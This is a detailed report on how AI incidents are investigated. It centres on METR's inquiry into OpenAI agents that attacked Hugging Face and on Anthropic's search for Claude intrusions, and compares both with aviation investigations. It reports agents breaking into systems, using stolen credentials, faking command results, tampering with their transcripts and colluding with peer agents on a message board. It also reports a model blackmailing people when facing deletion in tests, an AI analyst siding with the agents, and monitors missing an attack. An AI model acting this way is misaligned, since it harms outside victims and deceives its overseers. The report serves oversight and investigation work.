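These exclusions removed most of the root-cause analysis. One researcher told METR that OpenAI had trained agents to collaborate with other agents in certain cases, which could explain why the agents went along with requests from strangers on a message board. METR could not pursue this promising lead because it was out of scope.

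METR's access improved within the agreed scope as it found gaps. For the first two visits it had about 285 transcripts, which OpenAI had selected by searching for signs of the intrusion. METR noted in its second draft that the data was incomplete, and OpenAI then provided 1,196 transcripts from a broader search for any agent that had used the main message board.

On the third visit, METR also corrected a basic misunderstanding. It had thought that "PHASEONE", a term in the agents' messages and reasoning, meant a stage of one of their projects, but it was the name of an agent, usually one that had coordinated much of the work. If the inquiry had ended after two days as planned, METR might well have published that mistake.

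METR also spoke in some depth with nine researchers. It had asked for people investigating the incident, and it questioned them about their impressions of the agents and how OpenAI had assembled the data. An aviation investigator would also want to question the people who set up the flight. The equivalents here are the staff who configured the tests and the managers who approved them, but the seven questions did not cover their decisions.

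### How independent the inquiry was

OpenAI could redact any non-public information from METR's report except the general scope and terms of the engagement. METR could tell readers whether the redactions had removed anything important. It said that, apart from redactions noted in the text, OpenAI had removed nothing that mattered to METR's conclusions.

However, the noted redactions matter for finding a root cause. One removed some context about how OpenAI had trained and used the main model. OpenAI also allowed METR to quote only thirty snippets of raw reasoning text, citing intellectual property. METR's private report to the company had contained over a hundred, and METR paraphrased some of the others.

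Most of the evidence against calling the inquiry independent comes from METR's own disclosures. The company under investigation chose the dates, had to agree to the questions, selected the transcripts and could cut material from the resulting report. It also supplied GPT-5.6 Sol, the AI that did most of the reading. That model was one of the two known to have taken part in the attack, and METR could not rule out that it had lied in some of its analysis.

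The most serious objection is that METR depends on good relations with developers, which can put pressure on it even without payment. METR acknowledged in a footnote that its work relies on these relations and that it had worried about discouraging companies from bringing in outsiders after future incidents. It wrote that these considerations affected judgement calls during drafting, editing and redaction.

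METR replies that it still stands by its substantive conclusions on the agreed questions. It also argues that OpenAI was very forthcoming and that bringing in researchers early sets a good precedent. The report gives this reply some support. METR described agents that recognised the attack as out of scope and unethical but joined anyway, and it published a long list of what it had not examined. It also told readers that it had not seen OpenAI's report before publication and had not confirmed its contents.

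METR's findings about what the agents did deserve considerable trust, subject to the limits of its data and the AI assistants it used. But its report provides no assurance about OpenAI's safeguards or remedies. Few readers of a news story about an "independent investigation" would realize that the report leaves these out.

### Anthropic's wider terms

Anthropic's agreement with METR, announced in September 2026, is more generous. It lasts eight weeks at first, and the two sides can extend it. Anthropic intends to give METR as much time as METR thinks it needs. METR can read transcripts from outside the period of the incidents to look for earlier signs of the same behaviour. It can also interview employees, who have permission to share confidential information.

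METR's report on the Claude intrusions had not appeared by early December 2026. Eight weeks from the announcement would have ended by late November, so METR may have asked for more time, which would be a good use of the extension clause. It also had plenty of other work. One METR employee and one from Redwood had spent three weeks attacking OpenAI's internal monitoring system to find its weaknesses, according to METR's list of publications, and METR was also assessing Anthropic's research. If two leading developers depend on the same small nonprofit, several incidents in one month could leave it short of staff.

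In October, Anthropic expanded METR's general access to what *An update on independent evaluators* (Anthropic, 2026) calls "employee-like access". EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that six METR staff received workspace, company equipment and the use of internal tools, but Anthropic can still require some redactions. The same article cites Irene Solaiman, head of policy at Hugging Face, as saying that expertise and repeatable tests matter alongside access.

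Anthropic's criteria for evaluators include expertise and independence, and it thinks evaluators should not hold shares in the company they evaluate or depend on it. METR meets this standard on shares and fees, but its footnote about OpenAI describes another form of dependence. METR could more easily criticise a company harshly if that company could not end its access.

### What redaction hides

A company may not use all the formal powers it holds over a review. In a lighter form of review, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the document. Anthropic could have redacted or vetoed their review, but it removed nothing, and the reviewers changed none of their conclusions during its checks.

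Two weeks later METR published *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), a much deeper study with far larger gaps, which examined how much AI was speeding up the company's research. The team was equivalent to about two and a half people working full-time for eleven weeks, and METR again took no fee, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). The team interviewed about fifteen employees and reviewed internal data on computing power, staffing and model performance. METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-defined tasks at around twice the earlier rate.

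Anthropic then redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. It said it was removing confidential information that could help other developers move faster. METR had negotiated the right to disclose the redactions, and it published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss.

The table shows readers where the gaps are but doesn't let them check the conclusion. METR acknowledges that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, so a second opinion would be useful. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR's estimate of the acceleration ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on how it analysed the benchmarks, and was 1.4 times when it included models from other developers. A reader who disagreed with METR's judgements could not redo the analysis using the missing evidence.

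A company's public account can also omit doubts that appear in its private one. In August Anthropic told the public that AI was significantly speeding up its research, but not yet by a factor of two. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the private version gave a central estimate just below two and said the true figure could plausibly be higher. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the private indicators and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that catastrophic risk from the July models was low, but said they might already have crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. Only someone with access to both versions could have noticed the difference in wording.

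| Inquiry by METR | Time and staff | What METR could use | What readers lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Review of Anthropic's risk report on misalignment | Three authors | The internal risk report only | Nothing, though Anthropic had a veto |
| OpenAI's attack on Hugging Face | Three people, six days on site | About 1,300 transcripts, the message board, nine researchers | Some context on training, and much of the raw reasoning text |
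| AI's effect on Anthropic's research | About 2.5 full-time staff, eleven weeks | Internal data, about fifteen interviews | Most of the evidence METR found most informative |
| Four intrusions by Claude | Eight weeks, extendable | Wider transcripts, staff free to share confidential information | No report yet |

Redaction is likely to be a bigger problem for root-cause investigations than for simple chronologies, because explaining why an agent acted as it did may require describing the training tasks, the grading and the reasoning text, which competitors would like to see. A chronology of the agent's actions need not reveal much about how its developer trained it.

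An outside reviewer who sees the full text can at least judge whether each redaction is justified. METR (2026), in its review of an earlier Anthropic report, examined five redactions and the reason given for each. It generally accepted the reasons, but thought one passage labelled as intellectual property was only commercially sensitive. An agreement for an incident investigation could require the same check and require the investigator to publish any disagreement.

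### Whether staff can speak freely

Interviews can reveal what the logs don't contain, such as a warning someone ignored or a check that everyone assumed someone else had done. But interviews depend on employees believing they can answer without losing their jobs. A dispute at OpenAI in October 2026 put that belief in doubt.

On 9 October OpenAI announced that it had dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, for what it called a "breach of trust". The Associated Press gave both sides in *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026). OpenAI said its investigation found violations of its policies on handling sensitive information, and that the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out".

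The researchers dispute that account and accuse the company of putting its interests before safety. Korbak reported being told that the problem was the way of communicating with METR, and replied that talking to METR was the job. In a letter, the three said they feared that communications about the dismissals had discouraged open disagreement on safety.

Without seeing the messages and the policies, outsiders cannot tell whether the researchers shared more than they were allowed to. A company has a legitimate interest in controlling who shares its secrets. But whoever was right, the episode leaves an employee who is about to meet an outside investigator more cautious and unsure which conversations are safe.

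Before the interviews start, it would help if the company stated in writing what staff may disclose and promised not to punish them for staying within those limits. Anthropic did at least the first of these when it permitted employees to share confidential information with METR. Investigators should also be able to choose whom they interview and to conduct the interviews without a manager present.

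### Getting evidence through a lawsuit

A plaintiff can investigate without the defendant's consent. In a US civil case, each side can demand relevant documents from the other and question witnesses under oath, a process called discovery. Judges can penalise a party that destroys evidence it should have kept. After the Capital One data breach of 2019, a federal court ordered the bank to give customers' lawyers a forensic report by the security company Mandiant. The bank had argued that the report was protected because its lawyers had commissioned it in preparation for litigation.

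Discovery is a poor way to find root causes, though. Lawyers look for facts that help prove or disprove liability, and they may ignore contributing factors that do neither. The process can take years. Courts often let companies keep technical documents confidential, and a settlement can end the case before anyone publishes a finding. After a near miss, there may be no victim with grounds to sue.

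### How aviation investigates accidents

Public investigators can pursue causes without having to win a case. Even a public body that cannot compel evidence can get a company to correct its public account. The Cyber Safety Review Board, a US government panel without that power, reviewed a 2023 intrusion into Microsoft's email service. Microsoft had published a post giving a likely root cause, then admitted to the board that the post was inaccurate. The board's 2024 report criticised the company for correcting the post only months later, after repeated questions from the board. In January 2025 the Department of Homeland Security dismissed the board's members while they were examining another major intrusion.

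Aviation investigators have a much firmer legal footing, starting with Annex 13 to the Chicago Convention, the main treaty on civil aviation. The International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), a UN agency, maintains the annex. Under Annex 13, the sole objective of an investigation is to prevent accidents and incidents, and "it is not the purpose of this activity to apportion blame or liability."

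Under Annex 13, the country where an accident happens must start an investigation. The country that registered the aircraft, the one that oversees its operator, and those responsible for its design and manufacture can each appoint a representative, with technical advisers. The investigating authority has to be independent and must have unhampered access to the wreckage, flight recorders and other relevant material. It should publish a final report within twelve months if possible, and otherwise an interim statement on each anniversary of the accident. The annex also covers serious incidents, meaning those with a high probability of an accident.

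In the United States, the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) does this work. It is separate from the Federal Aviation Administration, which writes and enforces the safety rules. Under chapter 11 of title 49 of the US Code, the NTSB can enter an accident site, inspect records and facilities, test parts, and subpoena witnesses and documents. Its investigation takes priority over those of other federal agencies unless the Attorney General, after consulting the Board's chair, finds that an intentional criminal act may have caused the accident, in which case the FBI takes priority.

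The NTSB can't order anyone to fix the problems it finds. It issues recommendations, and the Secretary of Transportation must reply within 90 days to those addressed to the department. How countries fund such bodies is a separate question from how they keep them independent.

#### The party system

The NTSB can't employ experts on every part of every aircraft, so it borrows them under the party system, set out in 49 CFR part 831. The investigator in charge can invite an airline, manufacturer, union or other organisation to take part if it was involved in the accident and can supply suitable technical staff. These staff work under the investigator's direction. They can't be lawyers or represent insurers or people claiming damages, and they need permission to release information about the investigation.

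Parties help gather facts and can submit their own proposed findings. The NTSB's staff do the official analysis, and its board members decide the probable cause.

The people who know most about an aircraft often work for the company with the most to lose. *Safety in the Skies*, a study the NTSB commissioned from the RAND Corporation in the late 1990s, warned that the prospect of large damages claims was creating conflicts of interest among the parties to investigations. It recommended that the NTSB make more use of independent experts. Victims' families have long objected that the companies can take part in the investigation while the families' representatives cannot.

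The NTSB can remove or restrict a party that breaks the rules. After an American Airlines jet ran off the end of a runway in Jackson Hole in December 2010, the airline's technicians downloaded data from the flight recorder before handing it over. The NTSB found no missing or altered data but still removed the airline from the investigation. In 2024, the NTSB cut off Boeing's access to investigative information after the company discussed non-public details of an investigation with reporters.

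#### Recorders and damages suits

Investigators can also count on a basic record, because regulations require large airliners to carry recorders. The flight data recorder keeps at least 25 hours of measurements, such as airspeed, altitude and the positions of the controls. The cockpit voice recorder captures the crew's speech and other cockpit sounds. After an accident, the airline has to preserve the recordings for at least 60 days, or longer if the NTSB asks.

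The rules have had gaps. When a panel blew out of an Alaska Airlines jet in January 2024, the voice recorder held only two hours of sound, and it recorded over the emergency because nobody switched it off in time. Later that year, Congress passed a law requiring recorders that keep 25 hours.

US law also limits how lawyers can use the NTSB's conclusions. Section 1154(b) of title 49 bars any part of a Board report from evidence in a civil suit for damages over the matters the report covers. Under NTSB regulations, lawyers may still use investigators' factual reports, and staff may testify about the facts they observed but not give opinions on the cause. A victim can therefore use much of the evidence but still has to prove the cause in court. Annex 13 also protects voice recordings and witness statements, unless a competent authority decides that the benefits of releasing them outweigh the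 harm to future investigations.

### Where the comparison holds for AI

Some of Annex 13 would transfer well to AI incidents. Its category of serious incidents is meant for cases like that of the internal research model that stopped its attack at Anthropic. Its division of roles between countries would also be useful when a model built in one country harms a company in another, since the developer's country could take part in the inquiry without running it.

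The party system fits too, because an investigator of a frontier model needs people who know how the developer trained it. In aviation, the public investigator sets the scope and the company's experts assist. METR's inquiry at OpenAI had much the same mix of company staff and outsiders, but the outsiders worked within a scope that OpenAI had to approve.

Under section 1114 of title 49, the NTSB can disclose a trade secret when necessary to protect health and safety. It normally gives the owner notice and a chance to comment first, but the Board decides. Under a similar rule for AI, a developer could argue for each redaction, but the investigator would make the final decision. The investigator would still need to be careful, because a published detail about training can help competitors in a way that a photograph of a broken part usually doesn't.

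A ban on using reports in damages suits would be harder to justify. In aviation, plaintiffs can build their own case from recorders, wreckage and the NTSB's factual reports. In an AI case, the developer may hold almost all the evidence, and few outside experts could interpret it. Barring victims from using the investigators' conclusions might then leave them with very little evidence. Any such ban should come with a requirement to release the factual record.

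Taking custody of a model's weights as evidence would also be more dangerous than taking custody of a wrecked engine, because anyone who stole the weights would have a working model. Investigators would probably have to use a sealed copy in a secure facility, possibly the developer's own.

AI incidents are also hard to classify as accidents or crimes. Hugging Face reported its break-in to the FBI before anyone knew that OpenAI's agents were responsible. Under rules like the NTSB's, such a case might begin as a criminal investigation and become a safety investigation only after someone identified who or what was responsible. Criminal and safety investigators would have to share evidence from the first day.

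Aviation's timetable would often be too slow for AI incidents. An aircraft type can stay in service for decades, so a finding that takes a year may still prevent many accidents. Anthropic was already testing Mythos 5.1, a successor to the model involved in its worst incident, when it published its September assessment. An AI investigator would have to publish interim findings within weeks and concentrate on causes that later models might inherit. Some authority would also need the power to act on those findings, which is one subject of the bills now before Congress.

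The weakest part of the comparison is the recorder. Regulations specify what an airliner's recorder must measure, and its readings come from sensors rather than from anyone with a stake in the outcome. No comparable standard exists for AI agents. The agent itself writes much of its transcript, and in the Hugging Face case some agents also faked the results of their commands. Even an investigator with full legal powers would have to work out how much of that record to believe.

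## Reconstructing events from the logs

Investigators can check a doubtful record against other records of the same events. If an action appears in the transcript, the developer's infrastructure logs and the logs of the outside system it reached, it almost certainly happened. An action that appears only in the transcript may have failed, or the agent may have faked it.

Hugging Face matched the agents' logs with its own. According to its account, quoted by Schneier on Security, it grouped roughly 17,600 of the agents' actions into about 6,280 clusters and mapped them to individual commands. The actions run from 9 to 13 July, longer than the intrusion itself, because they include the agents' search for somewhere to launch it from. The agents had split up and encrypted much of the code they sent, and Hugging Face used an AI model to decipher most of it.

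Careful accounts of the same event can disagree. METR reports that on 10 July an agent found two working Hugging Face credentials and posted them to the message board. OpenAI describes what seems to be the same event but counts 14 credentials. The two organizations may have counted different things. The discrepancy hardly affects the overall account, but it would matter a good deal to Hugging Face, which had to know whose accounts to secure.

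### Putting events in order

Before METR could build a timeline, it had to work out what counted as a message. Agents posted to the board by creating folders whose names were the messages, and they began each name with "zz" so that it would sort to the top. OpenAI's copy of the board's storage held about 20 million entries, of which about 1.2 million began with "zz". Most of these were fragments of files that agents had split into hundreds or thousands of pieces. METR reassembled what it could and counted more than 70,000 messages and files in total. With an OpenAI researcher's help, it also checked the other 18.8 million entries. Most seemed related to cheating but did not look like messages.

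To fill in the times missing from the transcripts, METR assumed that the steps between two moments when an agent saw the real time had each taken equally long. If step *n*₁ happened at time *t*₁ and step *n*₂ at time *t*₂, the estimate for a step *n* between them is:

*t* = *t*₁ + (*t*₂ − *t*₁) × (*n* − *n*₁) / (*n*₂ − *n*₁)

Suppose an agent saw the time at step 200 (14:00) and again at step 260 (14:10). Linear interpolation puts step 230 at 14:05. But if the agent spent nine of those ten minutes waiting for one command at step 210, step 230 actually happened at about 14:09:30.

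METR measured such errors by hiding known times one by one and estimating each from its neighbours. Across about 139,000 tests, the median error was 12 seconds, and 99.8% of the estimates were within five minutes. The largest error was about nine hours. These results somewhat overstate the method's accuracy, because known times tend to come in clusters and the estimates were best where known times were close together. METR also asked OpenAI for the true times of 20 actions, and METR's estimates were within a few minutes of them.

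The estimated times are accurate enough to follow the attack hour by hour, but not always to establish which agent did something first. METR describes one agent as the first to publicise a way of faking command results. At least three others seem to have managed it slightly earlier, unless their estimated times are wrong. One apparent case came before the message board existed, and METR suspects a mistake in the ordering or timing.

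To explain how the attack spread, METR also had to match messages to the agents that wrote and read them. Early on 11 July, one agent found that a malicious dataset could make a Hugging Face server disclose files. A second agent reproduced the trick and posted it to the board. The share of active agents in the attack then rose from about 20% to over 90%, and that afternoon an agent ran its own code on Hugging Face's servers. If METR had known only when each agent joined the attack, it could not have distinguished agents that copied the trick from agents that discovered it independently.

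### Checking for missing transcripts

A timeline can describe each event accurately and still leave out most of what happened. OpenAI's first selection of about 285 transcripts carried that risk. OpenAI had to already know how the attack worked to choose search terms, such as Hugging Face's web address or the vulnerabilities the agents had used, so the search could easily miss agents that had contributed in other ways.

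To test the selection, METR drew 100 random messages from the board, found that 15 concerned the Hugging Face attack, and looked for their authors in the transcripts. It found only three, and a more thorough search by OpenAI found six. Fifteen messages are too few for a precise estimate, since three out of 15 is consistent with a true share from about 4% to 48%. OpenAI then repeated the test with around 300 messages about the attack and traced 25% of them. Allowing for some missed matches, it estimated the coverage at roughly 30%.

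METR had asked for broader data earlier, but OpenAI preferred to use the existing set because assembling more would take substantial time. After the 30% estimate, OpenAI supplied the broader set, which brought METR's total to about 1,300.

METR traced another 100 random messages, this time on any subject. For 93 of them, it found the exact action that wrote the message. It linked six more to an agent or to a script an agent had written, and could not identify the author of the last one. The categories in its published breakdown add up to 101, so one of them is probably off by one. The best estimate is that agents in the dataset wrote 99% of the messages, though with a sample of this size the true share could be as low as about 95%.

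This was a good check, and other investigators could copy it wherever agents leave traces in a shared system. But because it started from messages on the main board, it could not reveal an agent that only read the board or one that communicated elsewhere. METR and OpenAI both found agents exchanging files through an outside service or through Hugging Face, and another board had been active about five hours before the main one. METR's scans suggested that these channels carried little of the traffic, but the scans covered only the transcripts METR had.

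### Letting AI read the record

Most transcripts were very long, often many millions of tokens. If they averaged five million, the 1,300 transcripts would contain about 4.9 billion words. Someone reading 250 words a minute for 2,000 hours a year would need more than 160 years to read them all. OpenAI eventually let METR process 400 million tokens a minute, fast enough for an AI model to read a set that size in about 16 minutes.

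METR ran twelve of these sweeps, each to find one kind of behaviour, such as attacking Hugging Face or deceiving people. GPT-5.6 Sol listed relevant passages and rated their importance. Other AI agents then read a selection and wrote summaries, and the investigators checked what they could. The agents produced well over a thousand pages of analysis, and METR did not have time to make much use of the results from three sweeps.

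The AI analysts made several kinds of mistake:

- One left a large amount of data out of an early chart, which METR did not notice for some time.
- One reported differences between two sets of transcripts that did not exist.
- A sweep for deception overlooked the faked command results, which METR discovered only in follow-up work. A later sweep designed to find them still missed some, including one by the agent that had started the board.
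- A sweep for agents that had considered alerting a human returned ten cases, of which only three to six were genuine.

METR thinks a reasonable human researcher with enough time would have avoided most of the errors, but acknowledges that people could not have done the work in six days.

Some of its numbers therefore deserve more confidence than others. The count of about 1,200 agents on the message board closely matches a simple text search that anyone with the data could repeat. The count of about 700 attackers depends on a model's judgement of what counted as taking part, and small changes in such a judgement can change the result substantially. For example, METR estimated that at least 20% of the agents were interested in tampering with their transcripts, but earlier estimates with looser criteria were around 50%.

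Findings that something did not happen are weaker still. METR's sweeps found only rare and weak signs that agents wanted to hide from people, but METR warns that the sweeps could have missed stronger examples, especially if there were only a few.

#### Summaries that took the agent's side

GPT-5.6 Sol also had a less obvious problem: it often adopted the point of view of the agent it was reading about. In one case, an agent used stolen credentials to propose a malicious change to a private Hugging Face code repository and labelled it routine diagnostics. The AI analyst's summary did not make clear that this was malicious and deceptive. The agent used a message board made up of other agents taking part in the same attack. When METR had another AI analyst review the case, it replied that the first might have overstated the concern, because the agent had approval from the board.

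Anthropic measured a similar effect in the monitor that would have missed the Mythos 5 attack. The monitor flagged about 1% of the model's actions when it could read the model's reasoning and about 50% when it could not.

Always removing the reasoning from the transcript would be a mistake, though. In the incident with Anthropic's internal research model, the monitor would probably have missed the harm if the model had not eventually acknowledged it in its reasoning. It makes sense to have one AI analyst read the full transcript and another read only the actions and their results, then have a person examine the cases where they disagree.

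#### Using a suspect as an analyst

GPT-5.6 Sol was the model behind about 5% of the agents in the Hugging Face attack. METR noticed no lies in the model's analysis, but was concerned that reading about so much cooperation between agents might make it more inclined to cover for them. Ordinary bias is more likely than deliberate sabotage, but either could make a summary too favorable to the agents.

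A model from another developer would be a useful check, even if it read only a sample. OpenAI might not have allowed investigators to send raw reasoning text to a competitor's service, but they could run an open-weight model, whose weights anyone can download, on an isolated machine at the company.

Hugging Face turned to such a model, GLM-5.2, after the safety filters on leading commercial models blocked its requests because the logs were full of real attack commands. With GLM-5.2, it did in hours what would usually have taken days. METR ran into similar filters at OpenAI, which gave it a version of GPT-5.6 Sol without them. An investigator should arrange access to a suitable model before an incident, since a victim may not get an unfiltered one from the company whose model attacked it.

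### Searching for incidents nobody has reported

OpenAI and METR knew that Hugging Face had been attacked and had to find the transcripts that explained the attack. Anthropic, by contrast, had a huge number of transcripts and did not know whether any of them contained an incident. It began its review on 23 July and found three incidents the next day. The two victims it managed to reach had not noticed anything, so they would not have prompted an investigation.

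That first review covered only runs in which Anthropic thought Claude could have reached the internet, and it used AI agents to speed up the search. SecurityWeek's *Widened Scan Turns Up Fourth Rogue Claude Cyber Incident* reports that the review missed the fourth incident because it left out a separate batch of transcripts.

Anthropic then greatly widened its search beyond cybersecurity tests to include many other evaluations, training environments and the logs of subagents, which are agents that carry out part of another agent's task.

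| Step | Transcripts | Result |
|---|---|---|
| July review | 141,006 | Three incidents, in six runs |
| Batch found in August | Not in the July review | A fourth incident, in one run |
| Wider scan, first stage: look for signs of internet access, such as web addresses | About 481 million | 9.2 million passed on |
| Wider scan, second stage: Claude reviews each one | 9.2 million | The same four incidents, and no others as severe |

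The first stage removed about 98% of the transcripts, so Claude had to review only about one in fifty. But that stage checked only for signs of internet access, so it could have discarded a run in which a model did something harmful entirely inside Anthropic's own network.

#### What the search could have missed

The false-negative rate is the share of real incidents that a search misses. A two-stage search finds an incident only if both stages catch it. If the first stage catches 95% of incidents and the second catches 90% of those, the whole search catches 0.95 × 0.90 = 85.5%, and its false-negative rate is 14.5%.

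The best evidence about Anthropic's rate is that the wider scan found all four known incidents again. This is reassuring, but four is a small number:

| False-negative rate | Chance of finding all four known incidents | Expected number missed for every four found |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 81% | 0.2 |
| 20% | 41% | 1 |
| 50% | 6% | 4 |

A search that missed one incident in five would still have a 41% chance of finding all four known incidents. Those four were probably also easier to find than an unknown one, because they all happened in the same contractor's test environments and Anthropic knew what they looked like when it ran the wider scan.

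Reading a random sample of the discarded transcripts would not rule out a large number of missed incidents. If Anthropic checked 10,000 of the roughly 472 million transcripts that the first stage rejected and found no incidents, it could be 95% confident, by a standard statistical rule, that the true rate was below about 3 in 10,000. The rejected transcripts could still contain up to about 140,000 incidents. Sampling works well for common problems like METR's missing authors, but it is almost useless for events as rare as seven runs in 481 million.

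It would be better for investigators to plant test cases in the logs. They could take realistic transcripts of known or staged incidents, vary the details, mix them in with the rest and count how many the search finds. If they planted 300 cases and the search found them all, they could be 95% confident that it missed no more than about 1% of incidents like those. They would still learn little about how well it finds kinds of incidents that nobody had thought to stage.

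Anthropic could also make the search more sensitive, but this would produce more false alarms. If the second stage wrongly flagged just 0.1% of the 9.2 million transcripts, people would have 9,200 to check. At half an hour each, that would take one person more than two years. A developer has to decide how many false alarms it can check, and it should publish its estimated false-negative rate alongside any claim to have found nothing more.

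### When the model is not the cause

The transcripts in both searches came from the developers' own tests and training, so their staff could read them freely, as they cannot with customers' conversations. In August and early September 2025, users complained that Claude's answers had got worse. The problem looked like normal variation at first, according to InfoQ's *Anthropic Reveals Three Infrastructure Bugs behind Claude Performance Issues* (2025).

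*A Postmortem of Three Recent Issues* (2025) describes how Anthropic eventually traced faulty responses from its models to three bugs in the systems that run them, rather than to the models' weights. One bug sent some requests to servers configured for much longer inputs. Another occasionally put Thai or Chinese characters into English answers. The third, in software that translates code for a particular type of chip, sometimes made the system choose the next token from the wrong candidates.

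The bugs overlapped, and Anthropic was running Claude on three types of hardware, so users reported a confusing mixture of symptoms. The misrouting bug affected 0.8% of requests to Claude Sonnet 4 when it began on 5 August. A routine change to how Anthropic distributed traffic later made it worse, and in the worst hour, on 31 August, it affected 16% of requests. Anthropic's usual tests missed the decline, partly because Claude often recovers from an isolated mistake.

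Privacy controls slowed the diagnosis further. They limited when engineers could look at users' conversations, particularly those not submitted as feedback. This protected customers but kept engineers from the examples they needed to reproduce the bugs. According to Anthropic's status page *Model output quality* (2025), the company announced on 12 September that it had identified the causes. This was more than five weeks after the first bug appeared, and only minutes after the company had added another model, Opus 3, to the list of those affected.

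Engineers can learn a lot about such a failure without reading any conversations. If the system logs which server, type of hardware and software version handled each request, they can check whether complaints cluster around one of them. A cluster would point to a fault in the infrastructure. If the complaints are spread evenly, the model itself or its instructions become more likely causes, and engineers will need to run the model again to test those explanations.

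## Re-running the incident

A log can show that an agent read a message and then attacked a server, but not whether the agent would have attacked without the message. To find that out, investigators have to put the same model back in the same situation, change one thing and see whether it still attacks.

*If we had a misalignment warning shot* collects ten cases in which a model's alarming behaviour turned out to have a more innocent explanation. Re-running the model often helped researchers find that explanation. In one case, researchers tested whether models facing deletion would blackmail people, and Claude Opus 4.1 did so in 86% of runs. The prompt told the model to consider what its situation implied for its ability to keep pursuing its goals. Without that instruction, the rate fell to 18%. Nobody could have discovered this from the original transcripts, because they all contained the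 instruction.

### What has to stay the same

The comparison works only if nothing else changes. According to *If we had a misalignment warning shot*, investigators need at least the transcript and snapshots of the agent's files, and even those may not be enough to recreate the incident.

One obstacle to reproducing an incident is that models choose their words partly at random, and small differences add up over a long run. The Mythos 5 transcript contains 1,881 actions. If a re-run had a 99.9% chance of matching each action, it would match all of them only about 15% of the time (0.999¹⁸⁸¹). With a 99% chance per action, it would almost never match them all.

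Setting the temperature to zero, so that the software always picks the most likely token, often doesn't make a model repeatable in practice, because computers round numbers as they calculate and the order of the steps affects the result. In standard 64-bit arithmetic, (10¹⁶ + 1) − 10¹⁶ comes to 0, while (10¹⁶ − 10¹⁶) + 1 comes to 1. When two tokens are almost equally likely, a rounding difference can change which one the software picks.

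*Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025), from the AI company Thinking Machines Lab, traces most of the variation between repeated runs to shared servers. Servers process several users' requests together, and the number of requests affects the order in which numbers are added, so the answer to one request can depend on how busy the server is. At temperature zero, the company gave a large Qwen model the same prompt 1,000 times and got 80 different answers. After it rewrote the relevant code, all 1,000 answers were identical. On a smaller model, the repeatable version took 42 seconds to do what normally took 26, though developers have since reported much smaller slowdowns.

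Being able to reproduce a run exactly helps investigators check that a transcript is genuine, provided someone also recorded the random numbers used in sampling. It is less useful for finding causes, because repeating the same attack reveals nothing new about it. Investigators can instead sample many varied continuations to measure how often the model attacks.

The environment is usually harder to recreate than the model's output. Websites change, and victims fix the weaknesses that let the agent in. Even if nothing had changed, re-running an attack on the live internet could harm the same people again. Anthropic had another Claude model invent plausible tool results instead, which avoids the danger but may change how the model under test behaves.

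Timing can matter too. The machine that Anthropic's internal research model was supposed to attack was set to shut down automatically after 24 hours. When it did, the model began looking for other targets. A shorter re-run would never have reached the shutdown. In the Hugging Face attack, each agent's environment included hundreds of other agents. Investigators could restart one agent with the messages it originally read, but as soon as it posted something new, the other agents' recorded replies would no longer fit.

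Investigators can't re-run an incident once the original model is unavailable. Providers regularly retire old models, and a newer version is a poor substitute. Anthropic gave nine models the Mythos 5 transcript up to the point where the model committed to its plan, then measured how often each declined to take the next step. Mythos 5 declined about 23% of the time, its successor Mythos 5.1 about 85%, and Opus 5 every time. An investigator who could test only Opus 5 might have dismissed the original attack as a fluke.

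### The OpenAI model nobody could query

About 95% of the agents in the Hugging Face attack ran on OpenAI's highly persistent internal model. OpenAI had deactivated and encrypted the model, so METR could read what those agents had done but could not restart any of them.

This ruled out some simple and informative tests. The agents had already worked out how to generate the secret text they were supposed to capture. They kept looking for ways to cheat because they wrongly thought the scorer would read their transcripts to check how they had obtained it. As METR understands it, OpenAI used no such check, so the agents could have scored perfectly by submitting what they had. An investigator could have restarted agents just before they joined the attack and told half of them the truth about the scorer. If the agents who had been told then submitted their answers and stopped, that would have been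 strong evidence that METR had understood their motive.

A second test could have removed the other agents' requests from the transcript. METR found that agents joined partly out of a general inclination to help their peers, but had to infer this from their reasoning. It also couldn't explain why agents that worked so hard to falsify their recorded actions seemed unconcerned that a scorer might read their reasoning. Asking the model about this at different points in the transcript would have been a good start.

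GPT-5.6 Sol, the model behind the other 5% or so, was still available. But Anthropic's comparison of nine models suggests that results from Sol would be weak evidence about a different model.

For such tests, investigators need to send the model an edited transcript and read what it writes next, including its reasoning, but they don't need their own copy of the weights. Ordinary customers often can't edit a model's earlier reasoning, so investigators may need special access. In July, Anthropic said the review it was discussing with METR would include sampling access to the relevant models, which could let METR repeat Anthropic's experiments and design its own.

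### Showing which model produced an output

An investigator with this kind of access still has to trust that the company has connected the right model. A later checkpoint might behave better, and a company could supply it by mistake or on purpose.

A cryptographic proof could settle whether a particular model produced a response. *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026) describes FlashProve, a prototype that Anthropic released in November 2026. The provider first publishes a short code that commits it to specific weights without revealing them. It can then attach to each response a proof, known as a zkSNARK, that those weights produced it. Anyone can check the proof without seeing the weights.

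Producing the proofs takes far more computing than producing the response. *Privacy-Preserving Mechanisms Enable Cheap Verifiable Inference of LLMs* (February 2026) described the best proofs of this kind as thousands of times slower than running the model normally. FlashProve reduces that to 70–95 times, according to Pogorelec (2026) in *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models*. Razzaq (2026), in *Anthropic Releases FlashProve*, gives its speed as 110 tokens a second on a single H100 chip for a 400-billion-parameter model. If that speed held for long inputs, proving a transcript of five million tokens would take about 12.6 hours. A company could afford this for a disputed transcript, but not for everything its models write.

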